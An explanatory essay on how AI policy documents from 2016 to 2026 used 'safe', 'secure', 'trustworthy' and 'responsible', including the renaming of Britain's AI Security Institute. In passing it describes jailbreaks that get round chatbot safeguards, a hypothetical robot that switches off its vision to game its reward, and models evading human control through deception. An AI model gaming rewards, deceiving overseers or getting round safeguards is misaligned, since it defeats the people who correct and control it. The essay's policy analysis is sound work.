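# How the words "safety", "security", "trustworthy" and "responsible" changed in AI policy documents, 2016 to 2026

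## What do "safe", "secure", "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI mean?

For a decade, governments, international bodies and companies have used the words "safe", "secure", "trustworthy" and "responsible" in documents about how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. The words appear in laws, summit declarations and company policies, and in the names of public institutes. "Safe" and "secure" are old engineering terms with fairly settled meanings outside AI. "Trustworthy" and "responsible" are broader and vaguer, and people often use them to cover everything else.

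The wording became political when governments began to change it. In November 2023 Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to examine frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute, within its Commerce Department, and has since renamed it twice, most recently in autumn 2026. Understanding the effect of such a change requires knowing what the words meant before, and specialists disagree about what they meant.

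### Safety and security in engineering

Engineers in older industries have long kept safety and security apart. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) finds this split in aviation, chemistry, power grids and nuclear energy. Safety work stops a system from harming the people and things around it, while security work stops hostile people from damaging or exploiting the system. Diplomats negotiated separate treaties on nuclear accidents and malicious acts, and the nuclear safety and security communities developed different rules for sharing information.

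Safety and security engineers also treat probability differently. Suppose a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in ordinary use. A safety engineer can estimate that figure from past data, weigh it against the severity of the harm, and may decide to accept the risk. But an attacker who finds the fault and controls the conditions that trigger it can set it off every time, so the relevant probability for a security engineer is 1. Qi and colleagues explain that this is why safety engineers tend to model likelihoods, while security engineers tend to model the worst case.

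*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates the same point with a message. Alice sends Bob some text along with a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob repeats the computation, and if noise on the line has changed a letter, the two numbers will almost certainly differ. This safety measure doesn't work against Eve, who rewrites the text on purpose and computes a new checksum to match. To stop Eve, Alice has to compute the number with a secret key that Eve doesn't have, which is a security measure because it is designed to stop an attacker.

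Some researchers disagree about whether safety or security problems change faster. *Building Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2024), treats security flaws as static because a flaw is in the code from the day somebody writes it. It argues that safety hazards can emerge years after release as society changes its mind about what is harmful. Qi and colleagues argue nearly the reverse, that accidental risks stay fairly stable once people have identified them, while attackers keep inventing new attacks. Both views can be right, because *Building Trust* is describing flaws in the code while Qi and colleagues are describing attacks.

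### Definitions by intent

Lin and colleagues apply the engineering distinction to AI, defining safety and security by intent. AI safety is a system's ability to avoid "unintended harmful outcomes" for individuals, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or setting are uncertain. AI security is its ability to withstand "intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations" while preserving confidentiality (its secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody corrupts it) and availability (it keeps running). A chatbot has a safety problem if inadequate training data leads it to give wrong medical advice, and a security problem if an attacker's crafted instruction makes it write malicious code.

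A security failure can cause a safety failure, as when a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it. The definitions cover that case well enough, but they don't cover plain misuse well. If someone openly asks a model for help with a scam and gets it, nobody has attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations, and the user intended the harm. Lin and colleagues list deliberate misuse under security in their table of examples, but their formal definition doesn't include it. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that some people feed a chatbot hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun, and that it is hard to say whether this makes them adversaries.

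The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, which "could be deliberate or accidental" and could be physical, psychological, social or economic. AI security was narrower and meant protecting AI systems from attackers. An AI system that helps with a scam is therefore a safety problem under the British definition but a security problem in Lin and colleagues' table. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert survey that the British government supported, also counts malicious use under safety.

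Researchers also disagree about whether safety or security is the broader term. Qi and colleagues cite a well-known 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which focuses on accidents. They also cite later work that counts many security problems as safety problems, and a security writer who treats safety as part of security. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that a threat is just one type of hazard, so a safety framework can often incorporate a security one. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, assigns adversarial threats and misuse to security, and uses "trustworthiness" for the combination of safety, security and practices such as testing and auditing.

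Disagreement over what these words mean matters beyond specialists because people write rules with them. Qi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which academics call for "AI safety" regulation and assume that this includes security. Policymakers who are used to the older distinction read the phrase narrowly and leave security out, and both sides think they agree. Funding has sometimes followed the narrow reading. Qi and colleagues cite a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems that explicitly excluded research on securing them against adversaries.

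### "Trustworthy" describes the system, "responsible" the people

The most widely cited list of what makes AI trustworthy comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency that later established the US institute. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and NIST now has a revised version in progress. Its chapter on *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) sets out seven characteristics:

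| Characteristic | What it asks for, in brief |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does its intended job and goes on doing it |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It prevents unauthorised access and use, and copes with unexpected events |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, and somebody answers for them |
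| Explainable and interpretable | People can find out how the system reached an output and what the output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | It respects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | The people in charge look for harmful bias and discrimination and deal with them |

"Safe" and "secure and resilient" are separate items on the NIST list. For safety, NIST recommends learning from transport and healthcare, and for security it refers readers to its own cybersecurity guidance. "Safe" is also much narrower here than in the British paper of the same year. A recruitment program that marks down women is a safety problem under the British definition, which includes social and economic harms, but mainly a fairness problem on the NIST list. The choice of word makes the most difference for societal harms like this one, which also include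 misinformation and loss of privacy.

NIST lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI but leaves the metrics and thresholds for them to human judgement. It also warns of trade-offs between the characteristics. For example, a system that is easier to interpret may protect privacy less well. NIST treats trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". Companies can therefore mean quite different things when they call a product trustworthy.

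"Responsible AI" mainly describes the conduct of the people behind a system, rather than the system itself. In the framework, NIST links the phrase to organisations' practices and to the "professional responsibility" of those who design, develop or deploy AI, with human centricity, social responsibility and sustainability as the core ideas. A responsible company might document its risks, tell customers what a model is bad at, and train its staff. These practices don't guarantee a trustworthy system, although NIST lists responsible design and deployment among the things that make a system safer.

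In practice the terms overlap. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) uses "responsible AI" as an umbrella term for research and practices aimed at safe, reliable and ethical systems. It includes technical defences against people who trick a chatbot into ignoring its rules, which makes security engineering part of responsible AI under its definition.

### The two senses of "AI security"

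"Security" has a further ambiguity that "safety" lacks. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from cyber threats or the implications of advanced AI for national security. In the second sense, the target is a country, and AI may be the weapon used against it.

Gekker and colleagues also describe how the first sense broadened. A decade ago, the field mostly studied inputs that fool image classifiers and other narrow programs, and ways to protect training data from tampering. As general-purpose models arrived, the field also began to study the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the help that models give hackers, and ways to contain AI agents that might themselves turn hostile. This is one form of terminology drift, in which a term stays the same but its meaning expands; in the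 other form, the term itself changes. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a standard vocabulary ninth among the most cost-effective things the field could do.

The British government has used "security" in both senses. Its 2023 definition was about protecting AI systems. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release of 14 February 2025 that announced the institute's new name, covered chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A criminal who uses a chatbot for fraud isn't attacking the chatbot, so most of that list falls outside the 2023 definition of AI security but within the 2023 definition of AI safety.

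In a statement to Parliament ten days later, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, the government warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and described the renamed institute as critical to dealing with these risks. Harm done by an AI system without a human attacker is a clear case of safety in the engineers' sense, but the government now included it under security.

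### A chatbot that gives weapons advice

Suppose a chatbot tells somebody how to make a chemical weapon. Each of the four words, with "secure" counted twice, suggests a different account of the failure:

| Word | What went wrong | Who is at fault | Who would test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | The model answered a question it should have refused | The developer, whose training left the flaw | The developer; the UK institute |
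| Secure (the system) | A user broke through the model's safeguards | The user, and the developer if the safeguards were weak | Specialists who attack the model to find its weak points, including at the UK institute |
| Secure (the nation) | Somebody came closer to having a weapon | The person who wants the weapon | The UK institute, with national security experts |
| Trustworthy | The system fell short on "safe", and perhaps on "secure and resilient" | Everybody who built or deployed it, in shares | Those organisations, using NIST's voluntary framework |
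| Responsible | The company released the model without enough checks or warnings | The company's managers and staff | The company's own reviewers |

The same recipe could come from a safety failure or a security failure, depending on how the user got it. If a curious teenager asked for it outright and the model provided it, Lin and colleagues would blame a flaw in the model and call it a safety failure. If the user had to write a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's controls, they would call it a security failure.

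Qi and colleagues show how the safety and security outlooks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same jailbreak. When researchers tricked a model into explaining how to build a bomb, critics of jailbreak research pointed out that the instructions were naive and impractical. That is a reasonable objection in terms of safety, because an answer that adds no danger does little harm. But from a security perspective, breaking the safeguard counts as a failure even if the instructions are useless, especially if developers plan to use the same kind of safeguard on much stronger models. The security argument has held up better because it never depended on the models of 2024 being weak.

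NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume on generative AI, has two entries that would cover a chatbot's advice about a weapon. It lists information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under "safe" and "explainable and interpretable". It lists dangerous or violent content, the entry that discusses jailbreaking, under "safe" and "secure and resilient". A footnote sorts the risks another way, with weapons information as misuse by humans and dangerous recommendations as a malfunction of the model. The same advice could fit either category, so the blame could fall on the user or on the model.

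The UK institute's founding plan for testing covered both readings. One set of evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold) would measure how far a model could help a malicious person with chemistry or biology. Another would try to break the safeguards. The AI Security Institute still tests leading systems before their public release. It was never a regulator, and the UK government said at the start that the institute would not designate any system as "safe". Its evaluations can show that a chatbot gives weapons advice without establishing who is to blame.

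Weapons advice fits under every one of these words, so changing the label is easy in that case. The biased recruitment program falls under "safe" in the British definition of 2023 and under "fair" on the NIST list, but it does not clearly fit either sense of "security".

### One Chinese word for both

Chinese technical writing normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "not all *anquan* is the same"; Zhao, 2026) opens with the renaming of the British institute, because the usual Chinese translation cannot show the change from "safety" to "security". When a Chinese policy document is translated into English, the translator has to choose one of the two words where the original left the meaning open.

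Zhao, who works on cyber security at Wuhan University, wants engineers to keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao*, a word familiar from diplomatic and public protection, for security. The argument rests on cases like that of a self-driving car whose makers claim that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker could get past the signature check on software updates and change how the car perceives the road, and this security threat defeats the safety claim. But reviewers who see it called an "*anquan* problem" in the review papers may only ask whether the hazard analysis was thorough, and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers.

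Zhao accepts that *anquan* is already fixed in Chinese statutes and national standards, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, and proposes keeping official titles as they are while authors add the new term in their own analysis. The car example is persuasive up to a point, but it is invented, and Zhao gives no count of real reviews that went wrong this way. English speakers already have separate words, yet they still sometimes use "AI safety" for deliberate attacks and "AI security" for accidents. A second Chinese word would therefore make the distinction available but wouldn't ensure that ministries observe it.

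### Label, mandate, money and tests

A change of vocabulary can happen at four levels, and the founding paper of the UK institute happens to illustrate all of them:

- **Label**: the word or name that a document or institution carries. In 2023 it was "AI Safety Institute".
- **Mandate**: what an institution is formally told to do and not to do. The new institute was to evaluate advanced AI, carry out research and share information. Regulation was not its job.
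- **Money**: budgets, and the staff and computing power they pay for. The government had put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute, and promised to continue its 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade if the need remained.
- **Tests**: what evaluators actually examine. The early plans had four areas: capabilities that could help malicious users, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.

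These levels can change independently. A government could change the label without changing the budget. It could also drop one of the four areas of testing under the same label, but it would probably issue a press release only for a change of label.

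## Which words did governments use from 2016 to 2024, and why did they change?

Between 2019 and 2022, governments mostly put "trustworthy" in the titles of their AI documents and treated "safe" as one of the qualities a trustworthy system should have. In 2023 they began putting "safety" in the titles, and Britain and the United States founded institutes with the word in their names. Officials had used the term "AI safety" since at least 2016, but in a narrower sense.

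### 2016: fairness for people, safety for machines

In October 2016, near the end of the Obama administration, the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of AI policy by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments. The survey drew on five public workshops and 161 written submissions. One chapter discussed both "fairness" and "safety", using "fairness" for programs that help make decisions about people, such as software that scores defendants for judges or sifts job applications, and "safety" for AI that controls physical equipment. The hard part of safety was moving a system from the "closed world" of the laboratory into the "open world", where it meets situations its designers did not foresee.

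The Council took its examples from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents published earlier that year. The paper describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to clean faster, switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for finding no mess, or experiment with a wet mop on an electrical outlet. For solutions, the Council looked to people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges, who have long experience of checking a design and making the case that it is safe.

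Under this division, a recruitment program that marks down women was a fairness problem, as was a photo-captioning program that labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas. The Council noted that fairness and safety share a technical core, because in both cases engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and gather evidence that failures are unlikely. It put security in a separate chapter, with diplomacy and weapons. Much of the discussion there was about cyber security, including using AI to defend networks and protecting AI systems from attackers.

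According to one passage on safety, developers should not deploy a system unless they have "justified confidence" that it is safe and controllable, but nobody had a legal duty to follow this. On safety, the Council recommended only that engineers and their professional societies keep building up a field of AI safety engineering. Its recommendations to federal agencies in the same chapter concerned whether systems that affect individuals work and are fair. The Department of Transportation was already adapting its own rules for self-driving cars and drones.

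Some researchers already used "AI safety" in a wider sense, for the problem of controlling future systems that might match or exceed people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, had sent the White House a submission on that problem. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the government's report "very promising" because it recommended research on longer-term capabilities. Officials went no further because they thought machines with broad, human-level intelligence were very unlikely within 20 years, according to the letter at the front of the government's report.

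### 2019: Europe and the OECD choose "trustworthy"

In Europe, "trustworthy" became the official word with the AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of December 2018. The AI HLEG was the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had appointed. The draft drew more than 500 comments, and the final version followed on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI has three components: it is lawful, ethical and robust. The experts then set seven requirements:

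- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

Safety is thus only part of one of the seven requirements, which also covers security, accuracy and reliability. Safety here mainly means having a fallback plan and minimizing unintentional harm. Discrimination comes under fairness, much as it did in the Obama report.

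The guidelines had no legal force. They came with a list of questions that organisations could use to assess themselves. Volunteers tested the list between June and December 2019, and the experts published a revised version in July 2020.

On 22 May 2019, six weeks after the European guidelines, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses two of the four words in one heading, "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", where "responsible" describes the stewardship and "trustworthy" describes the AI. NIST's later framework divides the two words in the same way. Safety appears in the fourth of five principles, "robustness, security and safety". An OECD recommendation isn't legally binding, but governments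 that sign up make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from the recommendation.

The OECD avoided the word "ethics". *Evolving with innovation*, its article on the principles, explains that ethics depend on values that differ between cultures. The OECD preferred terms such as "fairness" and "transparency" because they seemed clearer and easier to act on. That argument is reasonable, although people in different cultures also disagree about what is fair.

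The official texts justify the word "trustworthy" on the grounds that people who don't trust AI won't use it. On the day the European guidelines came out, the Commission issued a policy paper titled *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The preamble to the OECD recommendation calls trustworthiness a key factor in the spread of AI and expresses the hope of making it "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". The word therefore suited governments that wanted both protection and growth.

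Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and one of the European experts, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that machines cannot be trustworthy because only people can. He called "trustworthy AI" a marketing story that industry had invented. He also complained that the group had dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which would have ruled out uses such as autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. His point about machines is mostly a dispute over usage, since people do describe things like brakes as trustworthy. His complaint about red lines matters more, because developers can learn from a list of qualities how to build a system well, but not which systems they must not build.

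### The OECD's revision of 2024

The OECD revised its recommendation on 3 May 2024. The label stayed the same, but the text underneath changed a good deal. A copy of the OECD (2023) text from the previous November makes it possible to compare the two versions:

| Subject | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Risks a system should not pose | "unreasonable safety risk" | "unreasonable safety and/or security risks" |
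| Stopping a system | No specific provision | People can override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
| Misuse | The system should function appropriately under foreseeable misuse | The same, plus safeguards for intentional and unintentional misuse and for uses outside the intended purpose |
| Misinformation | No mention | Organisations should address misinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression |
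| Risks to manage | Privacy, digital security, safety and bias | Harmful bias, human rights "including safety, security, and privacy", and labour and intellectual property rights |

OECD (2024) attributes the changes to the arrival of general-purpose and generative AI. The word "trustworthy" stayed, but its meaning widened to include the ability to shut a system down, which researchers such as those at MIRI had worried about for years. It also now covered misinformation, a societal harm. By then the OECD recommendation had 47 adherents, including the EU.

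### Trump's two orders

Donald Trump adopted "trustworthy" in his first term and attached firmer duties to it than the Europeans or the OECD did. The White House's *Executive Order 13859*, which he signed on 11 February 2019, was mainly about keeping America's lead in AI. It gave the standards agency NIST 180 days to plan for technical standards in support of "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems", and made public trust one of five guiding principles. The order used "security" in two senses, as later British documents would. The standards were to make AI systems less vulnerable to attackers, and the government was to protect American AI technology from rival countries.

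The White House's *Executive Order 13960*, issued on 3 December 2020, used "trustworthy" in its title to describe AI in the federal government. It gave the same reason for the choice as the Europeans had, that the adoption of AI "will depend significantly on public trust". Trump set out nine principles for agencies that use AI. One was "safe, secure, and resilient", with an emphasis on resistance to manipulation and attack. Another was "responsible and traceable", which required agencies to define who does what. Others called for AI that is lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored.

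Unlike the international texts, the order gave particular officials specific tasks and deadlines. The government's chief information officers had 60 days to set a format for listing uses of AI. Each agency then had 180 days to draw up its list, and had to prepare a new one every year. If an agency found a system that did not meet the principles, it had another 120 days to write a plan to fix or retire the system. Agencies also had to publish their lists as far as they could.

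The order did not apply to the Defense Department, which had adopted its own ethical principles that February, or to the intelligence agencies. It also excluded AI research and AI inside ordinary commercial products such as word processors. Agencies were to carry out their plans "subject to existing resource levels", and nobody could sue to enforce the order. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 20 of 23 agencies had inventories, and that 15 of those inventories had gaps or errors.

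Still, Congress later gave the principles some support in the U.S. Code, which requires the White House budget office to consider them when it writes guidance on the government's use of AI. A Republican president had used "trustworthy" in the title of an official document that set deadlines almost three years before Joe Biden did, so the word was not exclusive to the American left or Brussels.

### What researchers found when they counted

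The documents discussed so far are prominent and might not be typical, but researchers have also studied larger collections. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents from governments, companies and other organisations. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Jessica Fjeld, Nele Achten and colleagues at Harvard, 2020) compared 36 prominent sets of principles. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) coded 74 national strategies from 2017 to 2025.

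| Survey | Documents | How many included each theme |
|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Transparency 73; justice and fairness 68; avoiding harm 60; responsibility 60; privacy 47; trust 28 |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Fairness 100%; privacy 97%; accountability 97%; transparency and explainability 94%; safety and security 81%; professional responsibility 78% |
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 | Ethical use of AI 68; human rights as a goal 23; national security as a goal 15 |

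Safety was already a common term before 2023, but it rarely appeared on its own. Jobin and colleagues counted it together with security under "non-maleficence", the duty to avoid harm. Fjeld and colleagues also put safety and security under one heading, but kept the engineers' distinction between the two. In the documents they collected, safety and security appeared less often than fairness or privacy.

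The figure for trust may be low because "trustworthy" usually names a whole list of principles. The European experts used it that way in their guidelines, which came out the same year as Jobin and colleagues' paper, and none of their seven requirements is called "trust".

Daniel Schiff and colleagues analysed 112 AI ethics documents from January 2016 to July 2019 (summarised in Tjondronegoro, *Strategic AI Governance*, 2024). They found that companies gave relatively high priority to social responsibility and trust, while governments paid more attention to economic growth and unemployment. This lends some support to Metzinger's suspicion that "trust" appealed to industry, but it doesn't show that industry invented the phrase "trustworthy AI".

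Faveri and Bhasin found near-unanimous support for "ethical" AI across the 74 strategies, but much less agreement on anything more specific. Human dignity appeared in fewer than 35 of them, as did diversity and inclusion. They warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt moral language without matching commitments. They acknowledge that their low count for national security may be misleading, because many countries cover defence in separate documents.

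The study can't show whether "safety" overtook the other words in 2023. Faveri and Bhasin recorded only whether a theme was present, so a passing mention counts as much as a title. They suggest safety frameworks as a theme for future coding, so the study has no figure for them. They count 51 of the 74 strategies as dating from 2022 or earlier, and they left out strategies that were not in English. The best evidence for the change in 2023 is therefore the documents from that year.

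### Why "safety" took the lead in 2023

In March 2023 the British government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* listed "safety, security and robustness" as one of five principles for regulators. By November the government had hosted an AI Safety Summit and opened an AI Safety Institute. The institute grew out of a body that was called the Foundation Model Taskforce in April and later the Frontier AI Taskforce. Four developments help explain this fast change.

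The earliest was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Until then, most AI rules had dealt with programs built for one purpose, such as scoring loans or steering cars. A general-purpose chatbot could write essays, give medical advice and explain chemistry to anybody who asked. ChatGPT's release explains why governments returned to the subject in a hurry, but it doesn't explain why they chose the word "safety", since the OECD responded to the same technology and kept "trustworthy".

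The researchers' warnings better explain why governments adopted the word "safety". In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to agree on shared safety protocols during the pause. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. People with these fears had called their field "AI safety" for years, and ministers picked up the term along with the concerns.

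There is some direct evidence that politicians heard these warnings. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the heads of the three companies on 24 May, and the government's account mentioned "existential threats". Two weeks later Sunak announced the summit. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence on extinction aloud to the European Parliament. Other researchers resisted the change of emphasis. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of large language models, replied to the open letter that talk of future catastrophe distracted from harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers and the spread of synthetic media. They objected partly to the word itself, because "safety" in its new use seemed to leave out the people whom "fairness" had covered.

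The American companies and the White House then gave the word a place in a formula. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a set of voluntary commitments under three headings:

- **Safety**: testing models before release, partly with outside experts, and sharing information about risks.
- **Security**: protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and making it easier for outsiders to report flaws.
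- **Trust**: marking AI-generated content, publishing what models can and cannot do, and researching societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.

The commitments distinguished unusually clearly between the words. "Safety" mostly meant pre-release testing, and bias came mainly under "trust". The commitments had no legal force, but the document that set them out was titled *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and Biden's executive order used the same three words in the same sequence three months later. Of the labels governments used in 2023, this one has the best-documented origin.

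The British AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, spread the word "safety" to other governments. Those that accepted the invitation had to send someone to discuss AI safety, and twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the summit's declaration. The summit also gave Britain and the United States a deadline for announcing their AI safety institutes. Sunak announced the British one on 26 October, and the United States announced its own on the summit's first day.

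The two governments meant different things by the word. In a speech in London that day, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, argued that a pensioner who loses health cover because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. She used the summit's vocabulary to bring societal harms back into the discussion.

These causes are hard to separate because the same people were involved in several of them. Within about two months, the heads of three companies signed the sentence on extinction, met Sunak, and agreed to the commitments in Washington. A government looking for a single word could have kept "trustworthy", but "safety" had the advantage that the alarmed researchers and the leading companies were both already using it.

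### "Safe, secure, and trustworthy"

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, on 30 October 2023. The first of its eight principles was that AI "must be safe and secure", which, according to the order, requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". The other principles covered innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and international leadership.

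The order defined dozens of terms, including "model weight" and "watermarking", but not "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy", so readers have to infer what those words meant from the duties it imposed. The strictest duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. The order's three examples of such threats were helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and what their safety tests had found. Until officials set a better threshold, these reporting requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were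 mainly biological sequences.

Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents demand information from industry, to make private companies report to the government. The earlier documents had not required this. The Obama report had asked professionals to make progress, and Trump's 2020 order had placed duties only on federal agencies.

In the order, "safety" covered more than extreme risks. The order's definition of red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws, included searching for "harmful or discriminatory outputs". But within five months, officials putting other parts of the order into practice used a narrower meaning that treated discrimination separately. In March 2024, the White House budget office told agencies to take special precautions with two kinds of AI, "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting". A program that controls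 a dam belonged in the first group and a program that screens job applicants in the second.

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through section 2(ggg) of Order 14148, which cancelled a long list of Biden's orders, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. On 23 January Trump signed Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under the Biden order and undo anything that obstructed the new policy. In December 2025, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump described the revoked order as an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and linked its revocation to Order 14179, although Order 14148 had revoked it three days earlier.

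The revocation ended the order's reporting duty for companies. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it. NIST's risk framework and Trump's own order on trustworthy AI stayed in place because they did not depend on Biden's order. NIST had published the framework nine months before Biden signed. The US institute also survived for the time being, because the Commerce Department had set it up and the order never mentioned it by name.

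On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The United States had drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. Unlike Biden's order, the resolution explains the phrase. It describes such systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical and inclusive, among other qualities, and as respectful of human rights and privacy. That description is close to the European and OECD lists of 2019, but it appears under the newer American phrase.

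The resolution applies only to civilian AI and imposes no legal duties. It emphasizes closing the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI, which probably helps explain its wide support. Governments with little interest in the risk of human extinction or in testing frontier models could still vote for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI if the phrase also came with a promise of computers and training.

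### The founding mandates of the two institutes

Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes in the same week, but the founding texts differ. The British texts are *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government paper that defined safety to include social and economic harms, and the announcement that accompanied it. The American text is the Commerce Department's announcement of 1 November 2023.

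| Question | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Where does it sit? | In the science and technology ministry | In NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| What is it for? | To "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI | To lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", above all by evaluating the most advanced models |
| What does it do? | Evaluates advanced systems, carries out basic safety research, and shares information | Develops standards, guidelines and tests, evaluates models, and provides places for researchers to test them |
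| Which societal harms does it cover? | "social harms like bias and misinformation" | "harmful algorithmic discrimination", loss of privacy, and undetected AI-generated content |
| Which extreme risks does it cover? | Help with weapons and cyber attacks, and loss of human control | "dangerous capabilities" |
| Can it regulate? | No, though its findings can inform the government | No, but it writes technical guidance that regulators can use in their own rules |

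Both institutes had mandates that covered societal harms as well as extreme risks. The British mandate covered bias because its definition of "safety" included it. The American institute was tasked with applying NIST's existing risk framework, which listed fairness separately from safety. Although the American institute had "safety" in its name, much of its remit on discrimination and privacy came from the older vocabulary of trustworthiness.

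The British government wanted its own scientists to examine models so that ministers would not have to rely on companies' assurances. The American institute was also meant to test models, but it had a larger role in writing guidance for others, as NIST has always done. Neither founding text reserved a fixed share of staff or money for societal harms, so the head of either institute could shift its work towards extreme risks without a change to its mandate.

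## What changed when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute?

The renamed institute's remit no longer included bias but covered more types of crime. It still included chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control. Peter Kyle, the Labour government's technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Over the next ten days, the government explained it in four slightly inconsistent texts.

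### Four accounts of the same change

The UK government issued a press release on the day of Kyle's speech, which it published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. On 24 February, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

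| Text | On bias and freedom of speech | On continuity | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, press release | The institute "will not focus on" them | The work "won't change" | Nothing |
| Kyle, speech | Staff "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination" | The new name fits what most people would expect the institute to do | It "would be catastrophic" |
| Kyle, letter | The institute "will not focus on" such issues | The institute "will continue to work closely with partners" | Risks may come from the models themselves |
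| Kyle, written statement | The work "doesn't centre on" them | These are "the priorities they have always focussed on" | As in the letter, and the institute is critical to dealing with it |

The later written statement put more emphasis on continuity than the press release did. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach to AI, while in the written statement they "will continue to be a driving principle". The statement is also softer on bias, since an institute whose work "doesn't centre on" bias could still do some work on it. But Kyle's letter of the same day still excluded bias outright, so the softer wording probably wasn't a change of policy.

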